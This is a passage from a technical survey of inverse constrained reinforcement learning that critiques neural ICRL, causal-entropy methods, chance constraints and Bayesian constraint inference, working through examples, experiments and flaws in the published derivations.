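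|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 70.5% | −0.353 | +0.353 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 21.0% | −0.189 | +0.021 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.4% | −0.023 | +0.0002 |

Training lowers φ on the lower bridge until the agent stops going there. The lower bridge earns more reward, so the agent still crosses it in 2.4% of runs at φ = 0.01, and φ keeps falling. Like the greedy search, the network learns little about actions that nobody has a reason to take, because the gradient is close to zero for routes the agent rarely uses.

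We should not read φ as a degree of confidence, although Liu and colleagues describe it as the probability that an action is safe. In the example, the demonstrations are the same in all three rows, but φ for the lower bridge falls from 0.5 to 0.01 only because training lasts longer.

The gradient can also lower φ on pairs that the demonstrations show to be safe. If demonstrators cross a cell once per run and the agent lingers there for five steps, the difference in visits is −4, and φ falls. The greedy search avoids this because it discards every candidate that appears in a demonstration. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) analyses a similar conflict in its own method. Where the agent's trajectories resemble the demonstrations, the update pushes the cost of the same behaviour both up and down, which slows learning. The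 method therefore fits a second network to the demonstrated pairs and gives little or no weight to agent trajectories that resemble them. Liu and colleagues point to another remedy, by Peng and Billard, which first identifies pairs that are reliably infeasible and then trains a classifier on those pairs and the demonstrations.

### The policy step

The second average in the gradient requires an agent that follows the current φ, so neural ICRL alternates between two steps. The policy step trains such an agent, and the constraint step uses its trajectories to update φ.

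In the policy step the constraint is fixed and the agent solves

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J(π) + (1/β) · H(π) − λ · (E[1 − φ(τ)] − α).

Here H(π) is the entropy of the agent's trajectories, and E[1 − φ(τ)] is their average cost. Anwar and colleagues improve the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They adjust λ during training, as Tessler and colleagues do. The constraint is meant to be hard, which would require a cost limit α of zero. No policy could meet that limit, because the sigmoid's output is always below 1 and so every trajectory has some cost. Anwar and colleagues therefore recommend a very small positive α.

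The paper's list of settings differs from this account in two places. It gives the budget as 0.0 for every experiment. If that value is exact, λ can only rise during training, because the cost is always above the budget. The list also gives the entropy bonus 1/β as 0.0 throughout, but the derivation of the gradient assumes the maximum-entropy distribution, which an agent reaches only with the entropy term. A PPO agent still behaves somewhat randomly while it learns, but without the bonus nothing keeps that randomness at the level the model assumes.

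The algorithm also departs from the theory. To prove that the policy step produces the maximum-entropy distribution, Anwar and colleagues set λ separately for each trajectory, to zero if the trajectory is allowed and to infinity if it isn't, but the algorithm uses a single λ for all trajectories. The agent's probabilities are then proportional to exp(β · (r(τ) − λ · (1 − φ(τ)))), whereas the gradient is derived for probabilities proportional to exp(β · r(τ)) · φ(τ). The two agree when φ(τ) is exactly 0 or 1 and λ is very large. For a trajectory with φ(τ) = 0.5, the second formula halves the weight, while the first divides it by about 148 if λ is 10 and β is 1. So the constraint step compares the demonstrations with an agent that is more cautious about doubtful trajectories than the second formula implies.

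### The constraint step

Training a new agent after every small change to φ would be very slow. Anwar and colleagues instead reuse each trained agent for up to ten updates of φ. One round of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Train the policy under the current φ.
2. Run the policy in the simulator and record its trajectories.
3. Weight each recorded step to correct for the changes in φ since the policy was trained.
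4. Update θ with the gradient, using the demonstrations and the weighted steps.
5. Estimate how far the policy is now out of date. If it is too far, or after ten updates, go back to step 1. Otherwise repeat steps 2 to 4.

The weights in step 3 are importance weights, a standard correction for averaging over samples from the wrong distribution. A trajectory that the old agent produced deserves the weight ω(τ) = φ_new(τ)/φ_old(τ), divided by the average of these weights. This is exact under the maximum-entropy model. However, a ratio of two long products can be extremely small or large, and then a handful of trajectories dominate the average. The method therefore weights each step separately:

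ω(s,a) = φ_new(s,a) / φ_old(s,a).

To derive the per-step weights, Anwar and colleagues explicitly assume that the partition function has hardly changed, so that Z_new ≈ Z_old. Their derivation also splits the average of a product over time steps into a product of averages, which is valid only if the steps are independent of one another. This is rarely true of a moving robot. Suppose φ drops from 0.9 to 0.6 on ten steps of a trajectory and stays the same on the rest. The exact correction multiplies the weight of the whole trajectory by (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%. The per-step correction gives those ten steps a weight of 67% and leaves the others at 100%. The approximation makes updates more stable but less accurate, and it is reasonable only while φ stays close to its old values.

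Step 5 is meant to keep the old agent's distribution close to the one that the new φ implies. Anwar and colleagues estimate the KL divergence between the two in both directions, and end the constraint step when the forward estimate (old relative to new) reaches 10 or the reverse estimate reaches 2.5. Both estimates come from the trajectory weights, so they require no further training.

The published upper bound on the forward divergence, 2 · log ω̄, is wrong. Under the model, this divergence is log ω̄ minus the average of log ω, where ω̄ is the average weight. If half of the old agent's trajectories keep their feasibility and the feasibility of the other half falls to a hundredth of its old value, the divergence is 1.62 but the supposed bound is −1.37. Whenever an update only lowers φ, no weight exceeds 1, so the bound is never positive and cannot reach the limit of 10 that would stop the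 updates. The formula for the reverse divergence is correct and gives 2.26 in this example, just under its limit. In practice, then, stopping the updates while the constraint is tightening depends on the reverse test.

Finally, Anwar and colleagues add a regulariser to the objective,

R(θ) = −δ · Σ |1 − φ(τ)|,

where the sum covers both the demonstrations and the agent's trajectories, and δ is 0.5 or 0.6 depending on the task. It pushes φ towards 1 unless the likelihood gives a good reason to lower it, and it plays the same part as a penalty on the size of the constraint set in the discrete case. It covers only trajectories that someone has taken. At a state that neither the demonstrators nor the agent ever reach, nothing in the objective determines φ, and its value depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

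### Experiments on a track and with two robots

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with simulated demonstrators. They measured the reward an agent collects in the true environment, where an episode ends at the first violation, and the number of violations per time step in the nominal environment, where the constraints are not enforced.

The first task, LapGridWorld, is about reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend. An agent moves clockwise or anticlockwise around a track on an 11-by-11 grid and earns 3 points each time it moves onto a tile with a dollar sign. The designer wants it to go clockwise. An agent trained without the constraint steps back and forth over one dollar tile and earns more than the demonstrator. Banning anticlockwise moves would stop this, and φ can express that ban because the action includes the direction of movement.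 The method received one 200-step demonstration.

The other two tasks use simulated robots, HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant. HalfCheetah has 18 state and 6 action dimensions, and Ant has 113 and 8. Anwar and colleagues changed the reward so that the robots get as much for running backwards as forwards. Running backwards is easier, so an unconstrained agent does that. The true environment forbids every position with x below −3, which makes the demonstrators run forwards. HalfCheetah had 10 demonstrations of 1,000 steps, and Ant had 45 of 500 steps. The constraint networks were small, with one layer of 20 units for the track and HalfCheetah and two layers of 40 for Ant.

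Two baselines received the same demonstrations:

- The binary classifier learns to separate demonstrated trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent, and its output then serves as φ in the policy step.
- GAIL-Constraint adapts generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a discriminator network learns to separate the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's while the agent earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as demonstrated. GAIL ignores the task reward, so Anwar and colleagues gave the adapted agent the reward r(s,a) + log φ(s,a), with the discriminator as φ.

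Neural ICRL matched the demonstrator on all three tasks, over five random seeds for the track and ten for each robot. GAIL-Constraint did equally well, and the classifier did much worse.

These results show that the trained agents obey the rule, but they give little evidence about whether φ has the right shape. A constraint network that forbids all backward movement, or everything off the demonstrated path, would score as well on the robot tasks as one that forbids exactly x < −3, because in each case the best permitted behaviour is to run forwards. Agents whose network forbids too much fail only when a new task requires something harmless that the demonstrators never did.

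Anwar and colleagues also tested the method on HalfCheetah without importance weights, without early stopping, and without either, and varied the number of updates per constraint step. They conclude that the method needs both importance weights and early stopping.

### Transferring the Ant constraint

To test φ itself, Anwar and colleagues used the constraint learned from Ant to train two other agents. The first is Ant with two legs disabled, which has to find a new way of walking, and the second is a point robot rewarded for moving counterclockwise around a circle of radius 10 centered at the origin. The ban on x < −3 cuts off about 40% of that circle, and the robot can still use the rest if the learned constraint is no broader than the ban.

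Only the agents that used neural ICRL's φ matched the demonstrator's performance. Agents that used φ from either baseline broke no rules but collected less reward than an agent trained without constraints, even though an unconstrained agent's episode ends as soon as it enters the forbidden area. Anwar and colleagues infer that both baselines learn constraints that are too restrictive. This is consistent with the lack of violations, since an agent that hardly moves never enters the forbidden area.

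The way the baselines learn φ makes this plausible. The classifier is trained to separate demonstrated from undemonstrated behaviour, so it treats any difference between the two as evidence of a prohibition. The problem with GAIL-Constraint is different. Once the agent imitates the demonstrator well, the discriminator can no longer separate them, and its output drifts towards 0.5 on demonstrated behaviour, while training still pushes it to reject anything else. This comes from how φ is trained, not from the reward formula. With β = 1 and an entropy term, an agent maximising r + log φ has exactly the distribution exp(r(τ)) · φ(τ) / Z from which neural ICRL derives its gradient.

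In the transfer test to the point robot, the constraint network could use only inputs that both robots share, and the two have no joints in common. Anwar and colleagues therefore trained it again on Ant with only the x and y coordinates as input. This built in substantial prior knowledge, that the rule concerns position, and reduced the problem from 121 dimensions to two. The problem would be much harder for a designer who doesn't know which inputs matter.

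Like the maximum-entropy model, neural ICRL is also limited to actions whose outcomes are certain. Anwar and colleagues suggest extending it to learn from recorded data alone, for systems such as industrial plants where even a simulator is difficult to build. Zhang and colleagues list neural ICRL among methods with few theoretical guarantees of recovering the right constraint. The transfer results are evidence that φ was close enough to the right constraint for two particular robots and one straight boundary.

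### Why long trajectories look forbidden

Multiplying φ over the steps makes the feasibility of a trajectory depend heavily on its length. Suppose a trained network gives φ = 0.99 to every step of a safe 1,000-step trajectory. The product is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, so the trajectory counts as almost certainly forbidden. A trajectory with one doubtful step at φ = 0.5 and 999 steps at φ = 1 has a feasibility of 0.5.

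| φ at every step | 200 steps (track) | 500 steps (Ant) | 1,000 steps (HalfCheetah) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.007 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The cost 1 − φ(τ) of a safe 1,000-step run falls below 0.01 only if φ is about 0.99999 at every step. Few networks with a sigmoid output are that precise across a whole state space.

The regulariser, as the paper writes it, is weakest on long trajectories, where it would be most useful for correcting this. It rewards φ(τ) close to 1, but its gradient is proportional to φ(τ), by the same identity that gave the likelihood gradient. When φ(τ) is 0.00004, the push towards 1 is 0.00004 times as strong as it would be for a fully feasible trajectory.

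Using a running sum of costs is gentler. Liu and colleagues report two versions from later work, 1 − φ(s,a) and −log φ(s,a). A safe run of 1,000 steps at φ = 0.99 then costs about 10 under either version. That is still ten times the cost of a single step with φ = 0 under the first version, so an agent with a tight budget could prefer a short forbidden route to a long safe one. The paper's settings include a cost discount factor of 0.99, which suggests that training also used a running sum. With this discount, the long safe run costs about 1, the same as one fully forbidden step at the start. Discounting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and the learned constraint still depends on how close φ is to 1 in harmless states.

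### A grid or a network

Stocking and colleagues handled continuous systems differently in the same year. They kept the greedy search's exact calculation and converted the continuous system into a table so that the calculation could run on it.

For the pendulum, a numerical solver starts at the centre of each cell, applies one torque for a fixed time Δt and finds the cell in which the pendulum ends up. Neighbouring cells in the table are therefore connected only if the physics allows it. For example, a pendulum swinging fast to the left can't move one cell to the right. The pendulum may pass through several cells within Δt, so the table also records every candidate region that the path crosses. Otherwise the agent could jump over a forbidden region between two permitted ones.

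If Δt is short, the pendulum often doesn't leave its cell, and the table wrongly records it as stationary. With only 100 cells, a Δt of 0.2 seconds gave poor results for this reason. A shorter Δt also means more transitions, and error accumulates because each one rounds the pendulum's position to the centre of a cell. Finer grids reduced the error in the simulated motion up to about 900 cells, but the inferred constraints had nearly stopped improving well before then, so approximate physics was good enough for ranking constraints, at least on this system.

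A separate optimiser produced the demonstrations, working on the continuous equations in steps of 0.01 seconds and without using the table. This is a harder test than Scobee and Sastry's first experiment, where the demonstrations came from the same model that the search used. Stocking and colleagues check only which candidate regions a demonstration passes through, so they do not have to translate it into a sequence of cells that may not exist in the table.

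For a system with two to four dimensions and known equations, the grid has the advantage over the network of not needing repeated training of agents. It also returns a ranked list of regions that a doctor or an engineer can inspect, and Bayes' rule can attach a probability to the most likely one. Neural ICRL returns a single function with no measure of confidence, and someone has to probe the network to find out what it forbids. But ten cells per dimension would give Ant 10^113 states, which makes a grid infeasible. The network also does not need the equations of motion, which the grid method needs for every cell and torque.

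### Rules about order

The greedy search and neural ICRL can both learn only rules about the current state and action. Many rules depend on what happened earlier, such as washing your hands before touching food, and φ has no record of earlier steps. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) tested neural ICRL on such rules.

In one of their navigation tasks, an agent must always avoid red regions, and must avoid blue regions until it has reached a green one. The state contains the agent's position, the goal, and the distance and direction to the nearest region of each colour, but not whether the agent has already reached a green region. A step into a blue region can therefore look the same before the agent reaches green, when it is forbidden, and afterwards, when it is allowed, so any value φ gives the step is wrong in at least one of the two cases.

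The other three tasks have rules of the same kind. An agent has to visit red, green and blue regions in that order, a roller has to press on a surface only between two points, and a gripper has to keep a peg in contact with the edge of a hole while tilting the peg and pushing it in. Each method learned from 20 demonstrations in the navigation tasks and 100 in the others, and received the features that the true rule depends on. Cho and colleagues compared five existing methods with their own, and counted an episode as a violation if it broke the rule at any time step.

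In the training environments, neural ICRL earned high rewards on the roller and peg tasks by breaking the rules. Cho and colleagues then used the learned constraints to train agents in new environments with different layouts, wavy surfaces or steeply tilted holes. The neural ICRL agents broke the rule in more than 85.9% of episodes on every task. The other existing methods did as badly, except for one imitation method on the roller task, whose agent often got stuck at the starting point.

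Their own method, ILCL, expresses rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A genetic algorithm combines and mutates formulas to find one that every demonstration satisfies and that as many of the agent's earlier trajectories as possible violate. An agent then trains with that formula as its constraint, and the two steps alternate as in neural ICRL. In the task with the green region, the true rule required the agent to stay more than 0.2 from red and more than 0.25 from blue until it came within 0.08 of green. One run of ILCL found a rule with the same "until" structure and distances of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081.

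ILCL broke the rules least often in all environments, but on the peg task it still violated the rule in 63.3% of episodes with new tilt angles. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to the strict count, since most violations were tiny, and partly to training with a Lagrange multiplier, which lets an agent accept some violations in exchange for reward. A separate check supports the second explanation. For one learned formula per task, they kept only the trajectories that fully obeyed it, and on average 7.8% of those broke the true rule. The formulas were therefore close to correct, and much of the failure came from agents that did not obey them.

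The comparison tests what φ can express, so better training would not have helped neural ICRL much. A state that includes the relevant history would help. ILCL gives its own agent such a state by adding a record of which parts of the formula the agent has fulfilled so far. With this record, a φ that depends only on the present could forbid blue before green and allow it afterwards. But ILCL builds the record from the formula it has just found. Neural ICRL has no formula, so a designer would have to guess which past events matter and add them to the state by hand.

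## Environments with random transitions

The maximum-entropy model fits environments where every action has one certain outcome, because choosing the actions then settles the whole trajectory. A driver on an icy road chooses when to brake but not whether the car skids. The obvious extension multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probabilities of its transitions:

P(τ) = exp(r(τ)) · p(s₁|s₀,a₀) · p(s₂|s₁,a₁) · … / Z,

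with β again absorbed into the reward. This formula goes wrong even in a single decision.

### A gamble in numbers

Suppose a demonstrator chooses once between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 3 or −3 with equal chance, which averages 0. The formula gives the safe action a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.72, a won gamble ½e³ ≈ 10.04, and a lost gamble ½e⁻³ ≈ 0.02. The last column shows the corrected model, which the next subsection explains.

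| Outcome | Reward | Trajectory formula | Causal-entropy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 21.3% | 73.1% |
| Gamble, won | 3 | 78.5% | 13.4% |
| Gamble, lost | −3 | 0.2% | 13.4% |

No demonstrator can behave as the trajectory formula predicts, because the formula treats the result of the gamble as part of the choice. Wins and losses must be equally common, so even a demonstrator who always gambles wins only half the time. Gleave and Toyer explain this by moving the transition probabilities into the exponent, where they act as a "log cost". In the example, the formula treats the agent as if it could guarantee a win by giving up log 2, or 0.69, of its reward. That leaves 2.31, which is more than the safe reward of 1. In Gleave and Toyer's own example, a lost gamble carries a penalty of 100, and a won one brings the same reward as the safe route, one step sooner. If later rewards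 are discounted heavily enough, the formula still favours the gamble.

In constraint inference, this error leads to inferring constraints that don't exist. Suppose five demonstrators all take the safe action. Under the trajectory formula, the chance of this without a constraint is about one in 2,300, which would lead us to conclude that the gamble is forbidden. Under the corrected model, the chance is 21%, so the demonstrations are only weak evidence of a constraint.

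### Causal entropy

The correction, which Ziebart introduced after his work on taxi routes, changes what the model maximises. The entropy of a whole trajectory has two parts:

entropy of the trajectory = entropy of the agent's choices + entropy of the environment's transitions.

The first part is the causal entropy. It sums, over time steps, how unpredictable the agent's action is given only what it knows at that moment, which in an MDP is the current state. An agent that maximises reward plus the entropy of the whole trajectory also gets a bonus for random transitions, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy". In the example, the coin toss adds 0.69 to the value of gambling for this agent, so it gambles 42% of the time, compared with 27% for an agent that maximises reward plus causal entropy.

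The policy with the highest causal entropy comes from a recursion that starts at the last time step and works backwards. Let Q_t(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s at time t, and V_t(s) the value of being in s (not the visit probability that the greedy search calls V). Then

Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ over s′ of p(s′|s,a) · V_{t+1}(s′)

V_t(s) = log Σ over permitted a of exp(Q_t(s,a))

π_t(a|s) = exp(Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s)) for permitted actions, and 0 for the rest.

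The Bellman equation of reinforcement learning is the same recursion with a plain maximum in the second line. The logarithm of summed exponentials is a softened maximum, so the version here is called the soft Bellman recursion. In the gamble example, Q is 1 for the safe action and 0 for gambling, which gives the 73.1% in the table.

The trajectory formula uses the same recursion, except that its first line replaces the average of V with log Σ p(s′|s,a) · exp(V_{t+1}(s′)). The best outcome dominates an average of exponentials, so the formula treats lucky outcomes as if the agent had chosen them. If each action has only one possible outcome, the two first lines are equal.

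Otherwise, the size of the difference depends on how much the possible outcomes differ in value. Suppose a step leads to a cell of value 0, except for a 10% chance of slipping to a cell of value −1. The plain average is −0.1 and the exponential one is −0.065, so the error is small. If the demonstrators respond ten times as strongly to reward, the values become 0 and −10, and the averages become −1 and −0.105. The trajectory formula then makes the step about 2.4 times as attractive as it should be. The error therefore grows as demonstrators get closer to optimal, although ICRL calls for near-optimal demonstrators.

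### Scoring every candidate in one sweep

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, adapted the greedy search to use causal entropy. The deterministic search adds the constraint that most reduces the partition function Z. The causal-entropy version replaces Z with exp(V₀(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. The two quantities are equal when transitions are deterministic.

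For each candidate i, they define a ratio F between the value of a state with the candidate added and its value under the constraints found so far:

F_t(s) = exp(V_t(s) with candidate i) / exp(V_t(s) without it).

The ratio is 1 if the ban costs the agent nothing and falls towards 0 as the ban removes more of what the agent would have done. It obeys its own backward recursion, starting from F = 1 at the end:

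F_t(s) = Σ over a of π_t(a|s) · (1 − m_i(s,a)) · exp(Σ over s′ of p(s′|s,a) · log F_{t+1}(s′)),

where π is the policy without the candidate and m_i(s,a) is 1 if the candidate forbids the pair. The recursion needs only quantities that the soft Bellman recursion already produces, so one backward sweep computes the policy and the ratios for all candidates. The search then adds the candidate with the lowest F at the start, provided it excludes no demonstration, and sweeps again. Scobee and Sastry's search needed a backward and a forward pass for each round.

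The exponential of an average logarithm is a geometric mean. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a state where the ban changes nothing (F = 1) and a state where it removes three quarters of the value (F = 0.25). The action keeps 50% of its weight, whereas an arithmetic mean would give 62.5%. If the ban leaves any possible next state with no permitted action, F is zero there and the action loses all its weight, however unlikely that state is.

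Choosing the lowest F maximises the likelihood only approximately. From the recursion, the log-probability of the actions in one recorded run is

r(τ) − V₀(s₀) + luck,

where the luck term adds up, over the steps, the value the demonstrator could expect after each action minus the value of the state that actually followed. McPherson and colleagues work with expected rewards, which removes this term. It averages out over many runs but not within a single one, and it changes with the constraint. Gleave and Toyer drop the same term when they derive the likelihood for inverse reinforcement learning, and they warn that this is exact only for the demonstrator's full distribution and reasonable for large sets of demonstrations. Five demonstrations with unusual luck could therefore put the candidates in the wrong order.

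### Limits on the chance of entering a state

Random transitions also complicate the definition of a forbidden state. If an agent can slip into a forbidden cell by accident, a strict ban on entering it would rule out every action in the neighbouring cells. And if even one demonstrator slipped into the cell, the method would no longer treat it as forbidden.

McPherson and colleagues therefore forbid actions by their risk. Their rule, called a chance constraint, sets a limit ψ(x) for each constrained state x and permits an action only if its chance of leading to x in the next step is at most ψ(x). A limit of 0 is equivalent to the earlier strict ban, and a limit of 1 is no constraint. The search for constraints is based on the risks demonstrators accepted, so slipping into x after a cautious action does not rule out x as a constrained state.

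Lowering a limit never reduces the likelihood, so the search sets each limit as low as the demonstrations allow. Each limit is the largest chance of entering x that any demonstrator accepted, or a higher value if some neighbouring state would otherwise have no permitted action. The largest recorded risk may be far below what the experts would tolerate, although McPherson and colleagues present the search as learning the experts' risk tolerance. The method can therefore over-constrain risk too. For example, a pilot who would accept a 5% risk but never met one above 1% gets a limit of 1%.

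The limits apply to each step and each state separately. An agent that takes a permitted 1% risk on each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of entering the forbidden state at least once. With a limit of 25%, a move that has a 20% chance of landing in each of four forbidden cells is permitted, even though it ends in one of them 80% of the time.

A soft constraint avoids these gaps because its budget covers the whole run. Liu and colleagues recommend soft constraints for noisy environments because they allow for violations caused by bad luck. They describe the method of Gaurav and colleagues, which learns a soft constraint by raising the cost of what its earlier agents did while keeping the demonstrators' average cost within the budget. The budget must be supplied separately, though, whereas McPherson and colleagues infer their limits from the demonstrations.

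### One hundred demonstrations on a slippery grid

McPherson and colleagues tested the search on a grid with moves in eight directions, where each move had a 10% chance of slipping in one of the other seven. They simulated 100 demonstrations from a noisy agent that minimised distance under the true constraints. They set the limit at 25% for every state constraint, true or candidate.

The first three picks greatly raised the likelihood of the demonstrations, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. The fifth pick was also a true constraint, and McPherson and colleagues report that the search had recovered the true set by then. But they also report that the search missed constraints outside the area the demonstrators had covered, and that its sixth pick was a harmless cell on the edge of that area. False bans are most likely there because a cell just beyond the demonstrators' usual paths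 still gets some visits in the model, so banning it removes more probability than banning a cell that nobody would visit.

The sixth pick also makes it hard to set a stopping threshold. The fifth pick was right, but the gains were already small, so a threshold strict enough to exclude the sixth might also have excluded the fifth.

Because the limit is fixed, this experiment gives no evidence about learning risk tolerance. A move aimed at a forbidden cell enters it 90% of the time, and a move in any other direction enters it about 1.4% of the time, so any limit between those two probabilities forbids the same moves. The experiment also doesn't run the ordinary search on the same data, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes the causal correction prevents.

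### A learned cost with causal entropy

The grid method needs every transition probability and a list of candidate constraints. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues replaced the list with a learned cost in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023; revised version in *Machine Learning*, 2025). The cost depends on f(s,a), a vector of numerical features that describe a state-action pair. The agent maximises its reward plus 1/β times its causal entropy, on condition that each feature's total over a run, with later steps discounted, matches the demonstrators' on average.

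They solve the dual problem, in which a vector of multipliers λ, one for each feature, turns the matching condition into a price:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J(π) + (1/β) · H(π) + λ · (demonstrators' average features − agent's average features).

For fixed multipliers λ, the best policy follows the soft Bellman recursion with λ · f(s,a) subtracted from the reward, so the learned cost is c(s,a) = λ · f(s,a). After each round of policy training, a feature's multiplier rises if the agent shows more of that feature than the demonstrators do and falls if it shows less, but never below zero.

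Because the multipliers cannot be negative, the dual penalises an agent only for exceeding the demonstrators. The journal version states the condition as a two-sided match within a budget α, which is stricter than what the algorithm enforces. The budget also has the wrong sign in the published formula. Baert and colleagues suggest a larger α to tolerate imperfect demonstrators, but a positive α there raises the multipliers and tightens the constraint. Their experiments are unaffected because they set α to zero throughout.

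Baert and colleagues use a neural network to compute the features, because a fixed list would restrict the cost to weighted sums of the features on it. They first train the network to compress and reconstruct states and actions from the demonstrations and from an unconstrained agent. They then adjust it together with λ, raising the cost of what the agent does more often than the demonstrators.

This update has nearly the same form as the gradient of neural ICRL. Both methods train an actual policy in a simulator, so the agent cannot choose the outcomes of random transitions. However, neural ICRL still uses the trajectory formula in its importance weights. If the constraint network lowers φ on a cell that the agent only reaches by slipping, trajectories with those slips get smaller weights, as if the next agent could avoid slipping.

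A second difference may matter more under random transitions. Neural ICRL again has a cost budget of zero in this comparison, so its multiplier can only rise. The new method sets the budget at the demonstrators' average cost. If they slip into a costly cell in 2% of runs, a multiplier stops rising once the agent does so in no more than 2% of runs.

### Results against neural ICRL

Baert and colleagues drew demonstrations from agents they had trained with the true constraints. They measured violations as the share of time steps in which an agent broke a constraint, so their figures are not comparable with the share of episodes that contain a violation.

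The first environment is a grid where each step carries a penalty of 1 and, with a probability between 0 and 0.5, the environment ignores the agent's action and moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell. As the randomness increased, the new method earned a little less reward and broke the constraints slightly more often. Neural ICRL and a variational method built on the same trajectory model did well at low randomness but fell behind at higher levels. GAIL-Constraint, the imitation baseline, collected the most reward and broke the constraints most. A method from Chou and colleagues' line of work, which infers constraints from better trajectories not taken, recovered the true constraints perfectly without randomness but not reliably with it, since a lucky trajectory can earn more reward than the demonstrated one without breaking any constraint. Final violation rates for all methods lay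 between zero and roughly 10% of time steps, so the differences were modest.

The second set consists of five simulated robots with deterministic movements. The new method earned more reward with fewer violations than the other methods on HalfCheetah, a walker and an inverted pendulum, and did about as well as the others on Ant. On Swimmer it had the fewest violations and earned more reward than neural ICRL. When Baert and colleagues repeated the transfer of Ant's constraint to a damaged Ant and a point robot, their method did slightly better than neural ICRL.

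Causal entropy cannot explain the gain in these robot results, because when transitions are deterministic, their entropy is zero and the two kinds of entropy are the same. Something else in the method must explain it, and the ablations, which change one part at a time, suggest some candidates.

| Setting | HalfCheetah reward | Swimmer reward | Swimmer violations | Pendulum violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
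| Entropy weight 0.00001 | 3,895 | 177 | 33% | 22% |
| Entropy weight 0.0001 | 4,085 | 257 | 0.2% | 11% |
| Entropy weight 0.001 | 3,499 | 253 | 12% | 12% |
| Entropy weight 0.01 | 2,377 | 192 | 11% | 17% |
| No pre-training of features | 3,609 | 165 | 22% | 23% |

The entropy weight is 1/β. On Swimmer, changing it tenfold raises the violation rate from 0.2% to 12% or 33%, and leaving out the pre-training raises the rate to 22%. Differences this large could easily decide a comparison between two methods, depending on how carefully the experimenters tuned each one.

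The third environment uses recorded traffic on German highways. One task requires a minimum distance to other cars, and the other imposes a speed limit. The new method beat the others by a large margin, which Baert and colleagues attribute to the unpredictability of other drivers. Even the agent they trained on the true constraints could not avoid all violations, because some recordings begin with the car already breaking the rule.

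That explanation is plausible but unproven. In the experiments the entropy weight is 0.0001, or 0.00001 on the grid. At the grid's weight, the bonus for a fair coin toss is about 0.000007 units of reward, which hardly matters when every step carries a penalty of 1. Almost every action on the grid is also equally unpredictable, so there is little extra randomness for an agent to seek out. The advantage under random transitions more likely comes from the demonstrator-based limit and the absence of importance weights. A fairer test of causal entropy would change only the entropy term.

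The correction matters more for the exact search on a table, because that search evaluates the trajectory formula directly and without it would ban the gamble in the example. Causal entropy still leaves some false bans there, because it assumes that demonstrators care only about average reward. If ten people all avoid the gamble because they dislike risk, the corrected model gives that a probability of only 4.4% and leans towards a ban. McPherson and colleagues acknowledge that models of how people perceive risk might describe human experts better.

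### What still requires a table

McPherson and colleagues' search works only with discrete states and actions, and its computation grows with the cube of the number of states if every state is a candidate constraint. They suggest that a continuous version would amount to solving a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, a type of differential equation from control theory, but they do not develop that version.

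Liu and colleagues list Baert and colleagues' method as the one that handles both continuous states and random dynamics with causal entropy. Its convergence proof covers only the tabular case with finitely many actions and fixed features. When neural networks represent the policy and the features, there is no guarantee that training finds the right cost or that the agent obeys it. The method also does not recover chance constraints. The learned cost can be high for an action that often ends badly, but it combines the probability of the bad outcome with its severity and does not provide a separate risk limit.

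Random transitions also take agents to states that no demonstrator visited, where the learned cost is least reliable. Baert and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee safety far from the optimal path. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) addresses this problem, also using causal entropy and continuous domains. Its method raises the Q values of state-action pairs in the demonstrations and keeps the values in other states lower on average, accounting for the randomness of the environment and uncertainty about which states are safe. The aim is for an agent that lands in a probably unsafe state to choose the actions most likely to return it to safety.

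## A posterior distribution over constraint sets

The greedy search, neural ICRL and the causal-entropy methods each return a single constraint, without showing how strongly the demonstrations support each part of it. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) introduces Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning (BICRL), which computes a posterior distribution, the probability of each candidate constraint set given the demonstrations.

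### One detour at a fork

Suppose a walker reaches a fork where the shortcut is worth 10 and the detour 8, and β is 1. Before watching anyone, we think there is a 10% chance that the shortcut is forbidden, in which case taking it costs the walker a penalty of 10. If it is open, the walker takes the detour with probability e⁸/(e⁸ + e¹⁰), or 11.9%. If it is forbidden, the shortcut is worth 0 and the probability of a detour is 99.97%. After one detour, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the shortcut is forbidden as

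(0.1 × 0.9997) / (0.1 × 0.9997 + 0.9 × 0.119) ≈ 48%.

After five independent detours, the posterior probability that the shortcut is forbidden is 99.98%. The greedy search with Scobee and Sastry's threshold would have banned the shortcut after the first detour, because the ban removes 88% of the probability and the threshold is only 9.5%.

These percentages depend on β as well as on the walker's route. One detour raises the 10% to only 29% with β = 0.5, but to 86% with β = 2. The posterior covers only uncertainty about the constraint and assumes that the reward and β are correct, so an error in either can give a wrong conclusion high probability.

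### Why fragments of a recording are enough

Liu and colleagues write BICRL's likelihood with the causal-entropy policy. For a candidate constraint set C and a penalty w, which the agent pays in every state that belongs to C, the soft Bellman recursion gives the values Q and V. The probability of the recordings is then

P(D | C, w) = constant × the product, over all recorded pairs (s,a), of exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

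Each factor is the probability that a demonstrator who has reached state s chooses action a. The constant contains the transition probabilities, which don't depend on C or w and so don't affect the comparison between candidates.

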